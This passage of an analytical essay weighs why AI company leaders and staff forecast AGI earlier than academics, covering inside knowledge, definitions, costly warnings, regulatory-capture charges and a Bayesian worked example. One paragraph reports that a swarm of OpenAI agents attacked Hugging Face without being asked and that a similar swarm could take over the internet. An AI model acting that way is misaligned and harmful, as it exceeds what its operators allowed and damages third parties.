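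Companies also choose which inside knowledge to publish and when. Anthropic released its June figures while it was preparing to sell shares. The most striking figure, an eightfold increase in code, was also the least informative. Models were improving about twice as fast, so a reader who saw only the code figure could easily have overestimated how much progress had sped up.

Suppose AI company staff see each model four months before the public does. By METR's estimate, the length of task that AI can do now doubles every 3.6 months, which puts staff about one doubling ahead. Outsiders will catch up in four months, so this head start alone can't move anyone's forecast by decades. Inside data could do more if it showed that the whole trend was faster than outsiders believed. But even cutting the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 would bring forward the date when AI can do a ten-year software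 project by less than three years. The gap between many company leaders' dates and the LEAP experts' median of 2050 is two decades.

People who have seen private evidence still disagree with one another, which suggests that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Amodei and Hassabis both have access to unreleased models, but in January 2026 they disagreed about how quickly AI would learn to do natural science. Ilya Sutskever had such access for years at OpenAI and now runs his own company, yet his forecast range in November 2025 extended to 2045. Anthropic's staff and the American public also disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve, and knowing about next month's model helps only a little in predicting that.

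Developers' forecasts have been more accurate than most in recent years, though they have usually erred on the early side. Inside knowledge could explain this record, but so could selection, if optimists went to work at AI companies just before a period of unusually fast progress.

### Different definitions

Part of the gap exists because the two groups are forecasting different things. Amodei's "powerful AI" works through a computer, while the surveyed researchers' HLMI must also do every physical task. If definitions explained the whole gap, it would disappear whenever both groups answered the same question. It nearly did on the LEAP panel, but those questions didn't ask for an AGI date.

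Even a plainly worded claim from an insider can depend on an unstated definition. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote in July 2026 that leading companies were very close to AI that could exceed the best people "on almost every metric of intelligence". A professor could agree and still expect AGI in 2050, because metrics cover only what researchers already know how to measure. There are few good metrics for the abilities that Russell and Sutton consider missing, such as learning for months on the job.

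Different definitions probably explain a large part of the gap between company leaders and surveyed researchers. They can't explain the gap between Anthropic's staff and American adults, who gave very different answers to mostly identical questions.

### Warnings that seem to cost something

Claims that help the speaker are weak evidence, so the most interesting statements are those that seem likely to hurt the speaker's interests. *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, says that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that AI might then advance too quickly for anyone to understand or control. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

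Many of the signatories presumably own shares that would lose value if development slowed. Some went further in their personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that no company was willing to leave on its own.

But signing was less risky than it might appear. Employees were hardly defying their managers, since Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. They also asked only for the ability to slow down later. The statement shows that many people inside the companies take automated AI research seriously, but it contains no date, so it can't show how many expect it in 2027 and how many in 2035. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed or never seen it.

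Amodei called for an actual slowdown in September. He was worried by the faster progress and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In November he proposed legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself, but rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

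Amodei wrote that if every company followed his plan for coordinated pacing, they would have time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The burden comes from what Anthropic does alone, which so far is mainly giving outside evaluators the access an employee would have. He also says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clearer case of accepting a loss. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for its principles, but it isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive.

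People who leave an AI company have less to gain from its success. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. He still forecasts an early arrival of transformative AI, and his salary doesn't depend on that forecast, but he is now well known for it and would lose some standing if he abandoned it.

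Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, two months before the company went public. He said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the risk above 10% within ten years. Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low. These remarks are more about how dangerous AI is than about when transformative AI will arrive. Someone could put the risk at 10% over ten years and still expect AGI as late as 2035.

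### Whether the warnings are advertisements

Trent thinks such warnings don't hurt Anthropic, because existential risk is "the product". A company that says its technology might destroy the world also implies that the technology is extremely powerful, and customers and investors may hear only the claim about power. Anthropic can also use the warnings to present itself as the responsible choice.

Others suspect that Anthropic wants rules that favor it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). If mandatory testing cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a new company with $20 million in revenue could not afford it. A mandatory wait between generations of models would also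 make it harder for a rival to overtake the leader.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei is sincere but notes that he is "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, partly because the company already does much of what it wants the government to require of others. He also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, because if they earned a fifth as much as the people beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs there.

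The State of AI, a little-known site, published an argument against the claim that the fear is only marketing. It said that no bank selling a company's shares would want a headline, just before the sale, about the company's head of alignment saying there is no plan. Companies normally spend money to suppress such stories, and Coxon's resignation looks much more like an unwelcome accident than a deliberate move.

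If danger were Anthropic's main sales pitch, the company should have emphasised it in its prospectus, which it wrote for investors. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus instead mentioned existential risk briefly and described most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones. Nolan, who compared it with other companies' filings, thought its warnings were perhaps the wildest any company had ever given investors. Both descriptions can be fair, because Anthropic disclosed far more danger than a normal company does but far less than some of its own staff talk about. Its lawyers also had a reason to include the warnings, since investors can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out.

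The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, but it concerns the laws Amodei proposes. He may be right about the speed of AI and still propose laws that suit his company, so a forecaster can share Sacks's suspicion of those proposals without predicting a later date for AGI.

### How much a statement should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes it possible to compare cheap and costly statements. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a chief executive really believes AGI will arrive within five years. The executive then says so at a conference for investors. Someone who believed it would almost certainly say it, with a probability of 0.95. But someone who didn't believe it might well say it too, with a probability of 0.70, because it helps to raise money. The chance that the executive believes it is now

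(0.40 × 0.95) ÷ (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.70) = 0.38 ÷ 0.80 = 47.5%

The speech has raised the reader's estimate by only 7.5 percentage points.

Suppose instead that the executive cancels a profitable product and says that AGI is too close to release it safely. Few people would do this even if they believed it, so give it a probability of 0.40. Almost nobody would do it without believing it, so give that a probability of 0.05. Starting again from 40%, the result is

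(0.40 × 0.40) ÷ (0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05) = 0.16 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 84%

A believer is less likely to make the statement that requires a sacrifice than the easy one. But the statement that requires a sacrifice is much better evidence of belief, because a believer is eight times as likely as a non-believer to make it, compared with about 1.4 times for the easy one.

If a dramatic warning works as advertising, by bringing in customers or favorable laws, a non-believer has more reason to give one. If the probability that a non-believer gives a warning rises from 0.05 to 0.25, the final figure falls from 84% to 52%. The employees' letter and Amodei's essays probably fall between these two cases, and a resignation is closer to the case where the speaker gives something up.

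The large number of signatures adds less evidence than it seems to, because the 1,171 signatories work together, read the same internal messages and knew that their leaders had signed. If they had decided independently, their agreement would be overwhelming evidence that belief in fast progress is common in their companies.

Sincerity is also only half of the problem, because a sincere person can be wrong. Suppose the reader would give AGI a 45% chance of arriving within five years if the executive believed in it, and a 20% chance if not. Before hearing anything, the reader's overall estimate is

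0.40 × 45% + 0.60 × 20% = 30%

The probability that AGI is close rises to about 32% after the conference speech and about 41% after the cancelled product. Even proof that the executive was completely sincere could raise it only to 45%. A stronger selection effect lowers that ceiling, because a company that recruits believers will have sincere leaders whether or not AGI is close.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

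Each explanation predicts something that the others do not, and most of the tests would be fairly cheap.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Commercial interest | Leaders and staff give later dates in private forecasts with prizes for accuracy than they give in public, and dates move later again after people sell their shares |
| Academic interest | Professors give earlier dates in private than under their own names, and earlier dates once they have large computing budgets |
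| Selection | Recruits already give early dates on their first day at an AI company |
| Inside knowledge | Professors who spend a few months with unreleased models and internal data move most of the way towards the staff's dates |
| Different definitions | The gap nearly disappears when leaders, staff and professors answer one precise question |

The most useful single study would track the forecasts of new employees at AI developers over their first year. If professors gave a median of 2045, and recruits gave 2031 on their first day and 2030 a year later, selection would explain nearly all of the gap. If the recruits instead started at 2044 and reached 2030 within the year, something at the company must have changed their minds.

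If people forecast earlier dates after joining an AI developer, they may have learned something about AI there, or they may feel pressure to agree with their colleagues. Asking the same people again after they leave would help to distinguish the two. Those who had learned facts about AI should keep their early dates, adjusting only for later news, while those who had merely gone along with the group should drift back towards the dates professors give.

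Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with an employee's access, could provide a small version of this test now. Amodei says the first have started work. If they recorded their forecasts before they arrived and again every few months, the changes would show how much inside evidence affects the forecasts of someone the company did not hire. Karpf's worry applies here too, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to find the company's evidence convincing.
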